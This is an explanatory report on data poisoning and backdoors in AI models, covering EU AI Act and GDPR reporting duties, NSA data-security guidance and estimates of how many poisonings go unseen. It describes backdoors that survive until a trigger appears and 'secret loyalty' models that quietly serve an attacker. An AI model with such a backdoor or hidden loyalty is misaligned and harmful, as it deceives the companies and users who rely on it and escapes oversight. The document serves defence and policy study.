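In Souly's tests, training on the opposite behaviour weakened a backdoor a lot, so *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences, is a little too pessimistic when it says nobody yet knows how to remove learned backdoors effectively from deployed models. But a defender can only use this method after finding out what the backdoor does. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since three words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion combinations.

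All of this evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models, so it shows only that a backdoor could go unnoticed in a commercial model.

### Who has to be told

A victim that discovers poisoning usually has no duty to report it. The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating one. Article 15 says high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, be able to withstand attacks that include data poisoning, but it governs how companies design systems. The Act's reporting rule, Article 73, covers "serious incidents" and does not mention poisoning.

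Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must notify the national authority once it establishes that the system probably caused a serious incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the company using the system learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could destroy evidence.

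DLA Piper (2025) quotes a definition of "serious incident" that covers death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission treats sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But a malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms, so an attempted poisoning doesn't count, and neither does a poisoned answer that somebody caught before it caused harm.

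These rules will have little effect for at least another year. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but those rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has nothing to apply to before then. Most systems launched before the new dates will not be covered unless their design changes significantly.

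Developers of the largest general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The amendment to the EU AI Act did not postpone this duty, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to stay silent. But the duty does not require developers to tell the thousands of companies that use the model.

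Data-breach laws cover personal data, so they don't apply to a poisoning that involves none, such as a forged approval for a steel seal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts the unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach, along with theft and loss, and a company must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours if the breach puts people at risk. American state laws mostly apply when somebody obtains personal information without permission.

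For the pump maker and its suppliers, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Event | Duty to report |
|---|---|
| A forged approval wins a dishonest supplier an order | None under the AI Act or the GDPR |
| A planted document makes the assistant e-mail staff records to an outsider | To the data protection regulator, normally within 72 hours |
| Someone corrupts a hiring tool the company bought, and it unlawfully rejects applicants | None yet under Article 73; from December 2027 the tool's provider may have to report |
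| The base model's developer finds planted documents before they do any harm | Probably none |

In the second case, the regulator would probably record a data leak, because that is what the law covers, and the poisoning might appear only in the details. Article 73 doesn't require authorities to publish the reports they receive, so even a reported poisoning might never enter a public registry.

Any other reporting is voluntary. The Commission wants its rules to be compatible with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, which would make cases easier to compare, but neither the monitor nor the framework requires companies to report. A victim that reports an attack helps other companies but risks embarrassing itself. IBM doesn't name the dozen or so breached organisations that told its interviewers about poisoning, which suggests that some victims will describe an attack only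 in confidence.

### What official guidance asks companies to do

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance published in May by security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, is mostly about recording where data comes from and proving that nobody has changed it. Under the guidance, companies should keep a log of changes that nobody can rewrite, have each person digitally sign their edits, and store a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if they do. If a dataset fails the check just before training, the company should stop training and audit the data.

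The pump maker could sign the file of 4,000 purchase requests after someone has reviewed it, then check the signature before fine-tuning. This would reveal any change an intruder made after the review. It would not reveal bad examples that a contractor wrote before the review, because the signature only shows that the file is the one the company approved.

The agencies also warn about frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a site just before someone copies it for a dataset. Wikipedia publishes copies twice a month on a known schedule, and the guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Volunteers might correct a false edit within the hour, but a copy made before the correction would still contain it. The agencies suggest that sites copy pages in random order or freeze edits long enough to review them.

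The guidance recommends that companies buying a model ask the developer for a formal certificate that its training data contains no known compromised material. The word "known" weakens this considerably, because a developer that has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign the certificate. The agencies acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is still a "best-effort endeavor". A buyer would learn more by asking how the developer searched and what it found.

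Some of the advice works poorly against hidden attacks. The NSA says that a gradual change in a system's accuracy usually means data drift, in which the world has changed since training, whereas an abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule would have helped Microsoft with Tay, but a company relying on it would mistake a slow attack for drift, and a backdoor causes no change at all until its trigger appears. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, which would have done little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

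None of the guidance's ten general practices involves telling anyone about a poisoning. Companies that follow the guidance will be better able to discover what happened to their data, but outsiders may not hear about it.

### Why a hidden epidemic is unlikely

Poisoning may be uncommon even though it is possible and hard to detect, because attackers usually have quicker options, such as a forged invoice or an instruction hidden in an e-mail. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly describes hidden instructions as often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for clinical AI tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

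Profitable attacks are also hard to keep secret. A large theft would probably prompt an investigation, and frequent smaller ones give the victim many chances to notice. Suppose a fraudster's planted document has a 2% chance of being noticed each time it diverts a payment. After 100 diverted payments, the chance that somebody has noticed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

The number of poisonings that could have happened without a public case depends on how likely each one was to become public. If there have been *N* poisonings and each had a chance *c* of becoming public, the chance that none did is (1 − *c*)^*N*. This is about 5% when *N* = 3/*c*, so more poisonings than that would very probably have produced at least one public case.

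| Chance that a poisoning becomes public | Most poisonings that fit with no public case | As a share of 1 million companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% |

If attackers had poisoned 2% of a million companies, the rate that IBM's figures imply among breached firms, fewer than one case in about 6,700 would have become public. At IO's 26%, it would be fewer than one in 87,000. Companies do hide embarrassing incidents, but employees talk, suppliers sue and security firms like to publish what they find. Attacks that cause serious losses are very unlikely to stay secret on that scale.

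If many poisonings go undetected or unreported, they are probably ones that cause small or invisible losses. The calculation assumes that every poisoning has the same chance of surfacing, but one that wins a supplier a few extra orders a year may have almost none. The same is true of a poisoning meant to gain influence instead of money. Draganov and colleagues designed *Phantom Transfer* out of concern about "secret loyalties", models that quietly advance somebody's interests. A victim of such a model might never have a loss to investigate.

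### Evidence that would tell rare from unseen

The two explanations predict different things, so better evidence could separate them:

| Evidence | If poisoning is rare | If it is common but unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators audit randomly chosen companies | They find almost nothing | They find planted text that staff had missed |
| Companies start logging the source of every answer | Reports barely rise | Reports rise sharply, including old cases |
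| Police seize the records of criminal groups | Few mention poisoning AI | Price lists, customers and targets appear |
| Developers search old training sets for planted text | They find jokes, spam and researchers' tests | They find triggers tied to harmful behaviour |

So far, the first and last kinds of evidence barely exist. Developers have the training data but rarely publish what they find in it, so even a report that a thorough search found nothing would be informative.

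Researchers could also estimate the number of unseen cases by searching the same companies in two different ways, as biologists do when they count fish by catching them twice. Suppose staff at 500 companies report 12 planted documents, and an independent check of access logs finds 30, of which six are among the 12. The logs caught half of the cases that staff had found. If they also caught half of the rest, the total is

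12 × 30 / 6 = 60

Together, the two searches found 36 different documents, so about 24 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Clumsy forgeries are easier to find by either method, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out any document that neither method could ever find.

Any study of past poisoning depends on records that companies may not keep. An auditor investigating a year later needs the deleted documents, the earlier versions of training files and a list of the passages used to generate each answer.
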